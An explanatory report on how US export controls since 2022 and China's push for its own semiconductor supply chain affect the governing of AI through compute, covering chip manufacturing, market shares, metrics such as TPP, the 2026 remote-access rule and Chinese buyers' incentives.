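# Decoupling of Semiconductor Supply Chains and Its Consequences for Governing AI Through Compute

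## What does governing AI through compute mean, and why does it depend on who makes the chips?

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the chips that supply it. Compute governance means influencing how people develop or use AI by observing, allocating or restricting compute. Governments already subsidise chip factories, buy supercomputers for university researchers, and use export controls to require licences for sending certain chips abroad. All of these measures depend on the industry being concentrated. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands perform the hardest steps of making AI chips, so the governments with authority over those companies have a large influence on who gets the chips.

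That arrangement may not last. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them, and China is building up its own suppliers. Decoupling means replacing the shared supply chain with separate ones that do not need each other's inputs. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, calls the gradual division into two competing ecosystems "bifurcation", with one led by the United States and its allies and the other by China.

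*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute governance. AI has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Of these, compute has grown the most. The amount developers used to train notable systems doubled about every six months and rose by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Over the same period, the computing power a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so developers got much of the growth by buying more chips. A developer who cannot get chips in large numbers cannot build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day.

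### What is inside an AI chip

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, notes that "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that holds several. An AI chip is a package of this kind, built for data centres.

An AI chip package contains one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data and feed it to the logic. Each stack is made of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies. The stacks sit beside the logic because the link between the two needs thousands of tiny, densely packed wires. Those wires run through an interposer beneath them, usually a thin slab of silicon with copper routing. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several side by side. Blackwell, a recent chip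 generation from the American company Nvidia, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

Two things make the logic die so hard to manufacture, and the first is how densely its transistors are packed. The industry groups manufacturing methods into generations called process nodes, which are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser transistors. Epoch AI puts the density of one of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's 3-nanometre nodes at roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre.

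The other is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects are spread roughly evenly across a silicon wafer, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. If 70% of the dies for a phone processor of 137 square millimetres work, then at the same defect rate only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies will (0.7 raised to the power 800/137). A factory that can make phone chips at a profit may therefore be unable to make AI chips profitably.

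### Who performs each step

The supply chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto a wafer with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer features than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Sastry and colleagues note that EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. A manufacturer without EUV can partly make up for this by exposing the same layer repeatedly with DUV, but production is slower and more expensive.

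ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 records sales of €32.7 billion and 535 systems, and a base of 5,100 suppliers. Makers of both advanced memory and logic chips have adopted its current main EUV lithography machine, which processes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for an earlier model. One Dutch firm therefore supplies the equipment used to make both the memory and the logic in an AI chip. Yet a third of the machines it sold in 2025 went to China, according to Tom's Hardware, for factories working at older nodes. In lithography, the chokepoint (a step that so few firms can perform that a government with authority over them can block the rest) is therefore limited to the most advanced machines.

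Chipmaking also requires equipment besides lithography machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron and DISCO in Japan, sell tools for deposition, etching, inspection and wafer thinning. A supply chain free of American involvement would have to replace the American tools too.

The next company in the supply chain is the foundry, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%. These shares cover everything a foundry sells, including cheap power-management chips made on old nodes, so they probably understate TSMC's position in AI and certainly overstate SMIC's. For nodes of 10 nanometres and below,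 Sastry and colleagues cite a TSMC share of about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making up the rest.

TSMC has competitors in making the most advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reported that Intel and Samsung had both brought 2-nanometre products to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC's customers. If they win business from TSMC, the supply of advanced chips will depend less on one company, but Washington will not lose much of its control over that supply, since Intel is American and Samsung is based in South Korea, a US ally.

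Three companies supply the HBM market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% (the figures are rounded). SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American. The order of the top three can shift quickly, and SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, had reached 10% of the wider DRAM market by then but did not appear in the HBM table.

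Packaging brings logic and memory together on the interposer. TSMC is also the central firm in this step, with its CoWoS process. IDC (2026) reported in March that TSMC had raised its monthly CoWoS capacity target to 125,000 wafers. Packaging was long an unglamorous part of the business, and Chinese firms have decades of experience with ordinary packaging.

Chip design comes before all of these steps, and it is where newcomers have had the most success. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and Epoch AI estimates that its products still make up most of the world's AI compute. But some of the largest buyers now design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that five families account for the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power: Nvidia's processors, AMD's processors, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia,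 and the Ascend line from the Chinese company Huawei. Designers still need a company to manufacture their chips, and for the American families the leading-edge foundry is usually TSMC.

The finished chips end up in data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes most of the world's AI compute to the "hyperscalers", a label for Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, rent nearly all the compute they use. Renting matters for governance because the developer gets access to chips through another company, and a government can place duties on that company.

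Regulators have noticed that they can intervene in many places. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires a licence for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also leaves foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to clear advanced chips from designers the US government has not approved.

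### How to measure compute

Rules need a number, and the American one is total processing performance (TPP). It equals the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. (Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. Shorter numbers are less precise and quicker to process.) Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

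TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

With 8-bit numbers, the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is again about 15,800. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed, so the product stays about the same, and a manufacturer gains little by quoting the speed for whichever format is fastest.

A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) moved certain chip sales to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, about one and a third times that of an H100, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The applicant must also meet further conditions.

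Researchers use this kind of conversion to measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same TPP. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, which has a TPP of around 36,000, has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For most chips, this method gives nearly the same result as comparing TPP.

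Counting chips without converting them to H100-equivalents is badly misleading. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or almost four H100s per chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million.

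H100-equivalents are based on a chip's specification sheet and leave out memory, networking and software. Huawei's Ascend 950DT counts as roughly half an H100 but has comparable memory bandwidth, so the unit understates its value for work limited by memory bandwidth. However, Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, which reduces the chip's value in deployment. H100-equivalents are therefore good for comparing orders of magnitude but poor for measuring small differences.

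### Why compute is governable

Sastry and colleagues give four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

Large amounts of compute are detectable because they need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A determined owner might still hide such a site underground or inside another industrial plant. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not which model is running there or whether the computers are doing AI at all.

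Compute can be quantified, unlike the talent of a research team. A regulator can count chips, look up their performance and work out what their owner could have done with them. The number of operations in a training run equals the number of chips, times the peak operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that peak the developer achieves, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 20,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak would need about 195 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government.

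Compute is excludable because two people cannot use the same chip for different work at the same moment, and whoever holds a chip can unplug it. Algorithms and published models are harder to restrict, since a copy costs almost nothing and nobody can recall it. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

The supply chain for compute is also concentrated, which strengthens the other three properties. If a few factories make nearly every advanced chip, an official registry can record each one when it is made, and a secret factory for unregistered "ghost chips" is hardly feasible. The registry would also put little burden on everyone else, since Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022.

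What can a government do with these properties? Sastry and colleagues sort the possibilities into three capacities.

- **Visibility** is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Cloud companies could report very large customers, or chip sellers could log every transfer in a shared register.
- **Allocation** is changing who has compute. Subsidised computing for universities belongs here, and so do export controls, which Sastry and colleagues describe as negative redistribution.
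- **Enforcement** is responding to broken rules. A cloud provider can cut off a customer, and some researchers propose on-chip mechanisms that would limit what the hardware can do wherever it goes.

The list sets out options, and the 19 co-authors disagree about which would be desirable. They call the technical forms of enforcement highly speculative and warn repeatedly about threats to privacy and about the concentration of power.

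Who makes the chips matters much more for some parts of compute governance than for others. A Chinese-made chip uses power and takes up space in a building just as an American-designed one does, and anyone who knows its specification can make the same calculations about it. Excluding buyers does depend on who makes the chip, because before it is sold, only its makers and the governments with authority over them can withhold it. The United States can deny a chip to a Chinese buyer only if an American or allied company performs some step that the buyer cannot get done elsewhere. The same is true of attaching conditions to the sale, such as a registry entry or a built-in limit on use, because a buyer with another source can refuse them.

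Some weaknesses of compute governance have nothing to do with who makes the chips. Each year, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, although the most capable systems keep needing more. Some specialised models also need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 required. If governments lose influence over AI in the coming years, it will take some care to separate the effect of decoupling from the effect that more efficient training would have had anyway.

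### The decoupling argument

Sastry and colleagues raise their worry about decoupling in a single paragraph, in a list of ways compute governance might fail. They write that denying China chips creates stronger "economic incentives to build a supply chain free of U.S. involvement". Building one would be "incredibly challenging", but the effort could in time produce a wholly separate chain. Export controls are themselves a form of compute governance, so a government may weaken its power over chips by using it now.

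The paragraph compresses four claims:

1. Restricting a country's access to AI chips strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain free of US involvement.
2. The country can build such a chain, though with great difficulty and over a long time.
3. The separate chain reduces strategic interdependence, the condition in which each of two rivals would suffer serious loss if the other cut off trade.
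4. The separate chain reduces the ability to govern AI through compute.

The paragraph cites no evidence for any of these claims and words them cautiously ("could potentially"). That is reasonable in a paper about something else, but any one of the claims could be wrong even if the others are right.

Sastry and colleagues report the objection that China was working towards independence in chips long before the controls of October 2022, in which case the controls may have added only a little urgency to an existing incentive. Even if the incentive is as strong as anyone fears, China may not manage to build its own supply chain, or may build one so small and so far behind that it changes little, because money and determination alone do not produce an EUV machine.

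Interdependence could also survive the creation of a separate supply chain, or become one-sided. China supplies raw materials that chipmakers elsewhere need, and it has already put export controls on some of them in retaliation. If China made its own AI chips, it would no longer depend on foreign ones, but the United States would still depend on Chinese materials. The effect on governance depends largely on which of the three capacities is considered. Washington would find it harder to withhold chips from China, but its ability to observe large Chinese data centres from above would stay much the same.

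The claims also matter for different questions. Someone who wants to know whether compute governance will weaken needs the claims about building the chain and about governing without it, but doesn't need to know whether export controls caused the chain to exist. Someone deciding whether to impose or lift controls most needs the claim about incentives. If China would have built the same chain at the same speed without the controls, then they delayed its access to chips somewhat and did not weaken compute governance by pushing China to build its own. People who cite the decoupling argument against export controls often have evidence that China is building, but that alone does not settle whether the controls are the reason.

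## What has the United States restricted since 2022?

Whether US export controls pushed China to build its own semiconductor supply chain depends partly on what the controls cover and when each one began. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. It can require an export licence because of what a good is or who is buying it. BIS names the buyers it restricts on a register called the Entity List.

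Steinfeld (2025) notes in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that less than a decade earlier the United States had almost no controls on sending chip technology to China. The first controls targeted individual companies. BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020, and said it would by default deny SMIC anything uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. In October 2022 it extended controls from individual companies to China as a whole.

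| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First countrywide controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| July and September 2023 | Japanese and Dutch equipment controls take effect |
| October 2023 | Wider limits on chips and equipment |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, more equipment, over 140 new Entity List entries |
| January 2025 | Foundry presumption; AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced |
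| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some chip sales to China |
| November 2026 | Remote use of chips, five more countries, tighter foundry presumption |

### Finished chips

On 7 October 2022, BIS released a rule requiring a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them. The rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at its own calculations and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for the Chinese market that had slower links to other chips but kept most of their computing power.

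BIS closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the link-speed test and controlled any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, about 30% of an H100's. Lower limits apply to chips with high performance for their area, because a seller could otherwise split one large processor into several small ones.

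The chip controls also depend on where the buyer is headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence to receive a controlled chip, just as its parent in Beijing would. The United States has since loosened the controls for particular products, mainly Nvidia's H20 and H200.

### The machines that make chips

The October 2022 rule also required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, because under a ban on chips alone, Chinese foundries could have made replacements with imported machines. For logic chips, "advanced" meant nodes of 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Foreign companies with factories in China could apply for case-by-case review. The rule also barred Americans from supporting the development or production of chips at certain Chinese facilities. Within days, according to Steinfeld, US suppliers stopped installing equipment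 and pulled their workers out. Losing these workers matters even for machines a factory already owns, because chipmaking tools need regular servicing by people who know them.

The United States could not cut off China's access to chipmaking equipment by itself, since ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands had never let ASML send an EUV machine to China, and in September 2023 it added a licence requirement for the most capable DUV machines. It extended the requirement to two older models a year later. Less advanced DUV machines remained on sale, so China could still buy a third of the machines ASML sold in 2025.

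In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the purpose of its 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to "both purchase advanced computing chips and manufacture advanced chips". Controls on chips take effect as soon as deliveries stop, and a licence can undo them almost as quickly, but they leave every refused buyer looking for another supplier. Controls on chipmaking equipment limit how much that other supplier can produce. They work more slowly because machines already installed keep running, but a factory that fails to get a tool this year will make fewer chips for several years.

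Chip controls and equipment controls can have opposite effects on a Chinese chipmaker. If Washington had restricted only chips, it would have given Chinese manufacturers a protected market and let them import the machines to serve it. If it had restricted only equipment, those manufacturers would have struggled to expand while their customers kept buying from Nvidia. A claim that "export controls" helped or hurt China's chip industry is hard to assess unless it is clear which kind is meant.

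### How American law reaches goods made abroad

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule still gives the United States authority over them, because it extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

US export law can apply to a chip that never enters the United States. If a designer in Shanghai orders an AI chip from TSMC, the chip would be made in Taiwan and shipped directly to China, but it is still subject to US law because TSMC's factory uses American tools. If the chip's performance is above the limits, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver it, which BIS would normally refuse. TSMC has good reason to comply, because it cannot easily run its factories without American suppliers.

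In August 2020, BIS tightened its restrictions on Huawei by requiring a licence for goods from anywhere in the world if they involved US technology and were destined for Huawei's products. Steinfeld counts eight versions of this rule by 2025, some for particular companies and others for particular kinds of goods. Most date from after 2018. BIS can write a new version without Congress, can add companies to the Entity List without asking for public comment, and hears appeals against its own refusals.

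The United States can also control a foreign-made product because of the American parts it contains. Under the *de minimis* rule, products with only a small share of American parts normally fall outside US jurisdiction. In December 2024, BIS cut that allowance to zero for a wide range of chipmaking equipment, so a single American component can bring a machine under US jurisdiction. BIS also created a version of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands are exempt from that version, so their own governments still largely decide what their companies can sell to China from home.

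All of this authority depends on American technology being used somewhere in production. The rule would not cover a factory that used no American tools, software or parts, though no such factory makes leading AI chips today.

### Memory and foundry services

By late 2024, a Chinese company with its own chip design could still buy high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and try to have its logic dies made at a foreign foundry.

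In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturing equipment, and related software and technology through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule added eight entries to the list of controlled goods and revised eight others. HBM does not fit neatly into the distinction between products and means of production, because it is a finished product for SK Hynix but a component of AI chips for Huawei. Denying China HBM limits how many AI chips it can assemble, even if SMIC makes plenty of logic dies.

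Foundry services were harder to police because a foundry works from a customer's design file and may not know what the chip is for or who will end up with it. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security now presumes that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise.

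There were three ways to overcome the presumption, according to 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. The designer could be one that the US government had approved or authorised. Otherwise, the foundry could verify the chip, or an approved packaging company could package it and confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For comparison, an H100 has about 80 billion. At the density of TSMC's 3-nanometre node, 30 billion transistors would fit on about 134 square millimetres of silicon, roughly the area of a phone processor. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

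A transistor count is easy to check but also easy to design around. A Chinese company could set up a shell company in South-east Asia, divide its processor into pieces that each fall below the limit, and order them from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this. If a designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country of concern or one of five newly added countries, only the first route remains, in which the designer itself must be approved or authorised. 이 reports that smaller designers had been the main users of the other two routes, and that six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, so part of the burden will fall on firms in an allied country.

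### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration also issued a rule to control AI chips almost everywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have sorted countries into tiers with different conditions for importing advanced chips. It also put the first US export controls on model weights, the numbers a trained AI system consists of, but only for certain advanced models whose developers had not published the weights.

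American companies and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the administration still attached many of the rule's security and customer-checking conditions to individual deals, including licences for Middle Eastern countries and the chip sales to China that it had begun to consider.

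The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. But it kept the provision that applies the advanced-chip version of the foreign direct product rule to shipments to any country, as Morrison Foerster notes. An AI chip made in Taiwan with American tools is therefore subject to US export law whether it is shipped to China, Malaysia or Germany. Without this provision, a licence requirement for data centres "wherever located" would be much weaker, since it would miss chips shipped from one foreign country to another.

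### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The chips stayed in a data centre in a third country, and the customer sent in data and got back results. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity through the cloud is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

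The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this, effective 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it has legal force even though public comments are open until 19 January 2027. A BIS press release attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS rule. *Commerce department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal in which Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China.

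Under the rule, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre and the customer's office are, and it also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS decides applications case by case.

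"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of each chip added together. An H100's TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B300 performs 13.5 petaflops, or 13,500 trillion operations per second, with 4-bit numbers. The threshold therefore works out as:

H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

B300: 12,000,000 ÷ (13,500 × 4) ≈ 220 chips

If the B300s come in servers of eight, the data centre crosses the threshold with its twenty-eighth server, which is small by current standards. The 760 H100s would draw about one megawatt before cooling. Running at 30% of their peak, they would need about 14 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which 20,000 H100s could perform in 195 days. Nobody will train a frontier model below this threshold. But the same chips could train a specialised model, since they could perform 10²³ operations, more than AlphaFold 2 needed, in about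 five days. They could also run an existing model for many users.

Several provisions make the threshold harder to evade. Morrison Foerster explains that it treats "linked" data centres, which are networked to share resources and balance work, as one. The rule has no *de minimis* allowance for American chips built into foreign equipment. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator that imports chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

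Other parts look weaker. A Chinese developer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without any operator exceeding the threshold. It would have trouble training one large model across those sites, but could use them for many smaller jobs. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies run, are exempt, although they can run on the same chips as a language model. Switching a recommender cluster to training would require a licence, but BIS could enforce this only if it found out about the switch.

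BIS describes the new control as a "logical extension" of the existing ones. The rule also makes claims about the legal status of past data-centre rentals to Chinese customers, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have reason to contest the rule's claims.

### The five added countries

The second main part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, in which chips are passed on to a forbidden buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

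Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The American company still needs a licence if it plans to rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers, because the exemption does not cover the control on remote use.

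This is a considerable burden for countries that had been building data centres quickly. Singapore's government said it was studying the rule, and Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, and to lower their standing in the export control system.

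### What Congress may add

Nearly all these measures are regulations, which the executive branch can loosen or stop enforcing when it likes, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Congress is now close to writing some controls into law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed on 3 December that the Senate Banking Committee chair had backed a group of chip bills for the first time. The negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, contains three of them: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), both chambers had yet to hold final votes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) notes that the package covers chipmaking machines as well as chips and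 has bipartisan support.

The Chip Security Act would add a way to check where chips are after they are sold, which the earlier controls lack. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. This could be an on-chip mechanism that reveals the chip's approximate location by answering a signal, but physical inspections would also qualify. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text specifies only "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice.

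Whether the signalling version would work is also disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements. They never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

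## Do the restrictions cause China to build its own supply chain?

Export controls can push China towards its own supply chain only by changing the decisions of Chinese buyers, manufacturers and officials. The simplest of these decisions is a buyer's choice between a foreign chip and a Chinese one.

### A buyer's choice

Suppose a Chinese cloud company needs a certain amount of computing power and could buy it from Nvidia or from Huawei. Nvidia's chips do more work for the money, but Washington may cut off the supply. The company does better with Huawei when:

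domestic cost < foreign cost + (chance of being cut off × loss if cut off)

Both costs are for the same amount of useful compute. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT on price, on arithmetic speed in teraflops (trillions of operations per second, here with 4-bit numbers) and on memory bandwidth:

| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Price | about $40,000 | about $20,000 (assumed) |
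| Peak speed | 13,500 teraflops | 2,000 teraflops |
| Teraflops per dollar | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8,000 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s |

Matching the arithmetic performance of one B300 takes 6.75 Huawei chips, which together cost $135,000, or $95,000 more than the B300. The company should therefore choose Huawei only if the chance of being cut off, multiplied by the loss that would result, exceeds $95,000 per B300. If the company thinks the chance is one in two, the loss has to exceed $190,000 per B300, almost five times the B300's price.

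A cut-off may not be so costly, since chips that Nvidia has already delivered keep working. If the only consequence were having to buy from Huawei later, the company would risk paying an extra $95,000 then, which is better than certainly paying it now. A company that looks only at prices would therefore keep buying from Nvidia until the cut-off. Switching early makes sense only if a cut-off would do further damage, such as leaving a half-equipped data centre idle or forcing engineers to rewrite their software in a hurry while every other Chinese company joins the queue for Huawei's chips.

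The answer changes for work limited by memory bandwidth. When a language model generates text, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. The two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, so even a small risk of losing access to the other chip would lead buyers to choose Huawei's.

These figures probably overstate how well Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's. Nobody has published an authoritative price for the 950DT, and $20,000 is Epoch AI's assumption. Nvidia's more mature software also lets customers use more of a chip's peak speed. If the share of peak speed that Huawei's customers could use were only two-thirds of what Nvidia's customers get, matching a B300 would cost them about $200,000.

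The comparison is also hypothetical, because a Chinese company cannot expect to buy a B300 lawfully. The chip's TPP is 54,000, more than twice the limit for case-by-case review of sales to China. The price gap gives some idea of what that ban is worth to Huawei. In an open market with no risk of a cut-off, Huawei would have to charge about $5,900 for a 950DT to match the B300's arithmetic per dollar. The Chinese government could cover the difference with a subsidy of about $14,000 per chip, or 70% of the 950DT's price. The ban brings Huawei the same customers without a subsidy, and they pay the difference themselves.

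### Chip controls and equipment controls

Controls on finished chips raise the foreign side of the comparison. They make a cut-off more likely or, once a ban is in place, leave the buyer with whatever a smuggler or an overseas data centre charges. Controls on equipment raise the domestic side. Without EUV machines, SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does at 3 nanometres. Suppose, very roughly, that equal density would let the 950DT do twice the work for the same price. Matching a B300 would then take $67,500 worth of Huawei's chips, and the gap would shrink from $95,000 to $27,500. (The real saving would be smaller, because denser processes cost more per wafer.)

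Equipment controls raise Huawei's costs, but they also guarantee customers for Chinese toolmakers, just as chip controls do for Huawei. If SMIC cannot buy a machine from Applied Materials, a Chinese toolmaker such as Naura may win the order and could then use SMIC's factory to find the flaws in its own machine. A restriction at any stage of the supply chain protects the Chinese companies at that stage and raises costs for the Chinese companies that buy from them.

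Guaranteed customers do not ensure that Chinese chips work well. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers generally still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

Failures of this kind may make domestic chips easier to use over time, though. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies kept running into its limits and Nvidia kept fixing them. If export controls push more work onto Ascend chips, Huawei will learn from its customers in the same way, and may get an early look at how they design their models. Epoch AI considers this feedback loop real but still at an early stage, with Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's.

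*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three reasons Chinese buyers of older, simpler chips give for buying domestic ones. They want a hedge against new controls, they are responding to government mandates and prodding, and Chinese chips have become more competitive. When a buyer compares foreign and domestic chips, the hedge reflects the risk of losing foreign supply, and better Chinese chips lower the cost of buying domestic. Government pressure is separate from this comparison, because a company may buy Chinese chips to please officials even when they are a bad deal. CSIS does not say how much each reason contributes, and only the hedge is clearly an effect of export controls.

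CSIS also cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese suppliers will have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. But if Washington blocks imports, the domestic share rises even when Chinese factories make no more chips than before.

### What China would have done anyway

The Chinese government set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the countrywide controls, and made chips a priority of Made in China 2025, the industrial plan it published in 2015. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, argues from this history that the controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency. It says they made the drive much harder by restricting lithography tools, high-bandwidth memory and design software that China cannot reliably produce. As a result, Chinese AI companies need more chips, more power and larger data centres to reach the same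 performance.

The growth of China's older-node factories supports the first part of FDD's argument. According to CSIS, Chinese capacity for older nodes and commodity chips grew four times as fast as global demand between 2014 and 2025, and now makes up about half of the world total. The countrywide controls came late in that period and mostly don't cover those nodes. Fear of future controls may explain some of the growth, since buyers of these chips hedge too, but state support and ordinary competition must explain much of it.

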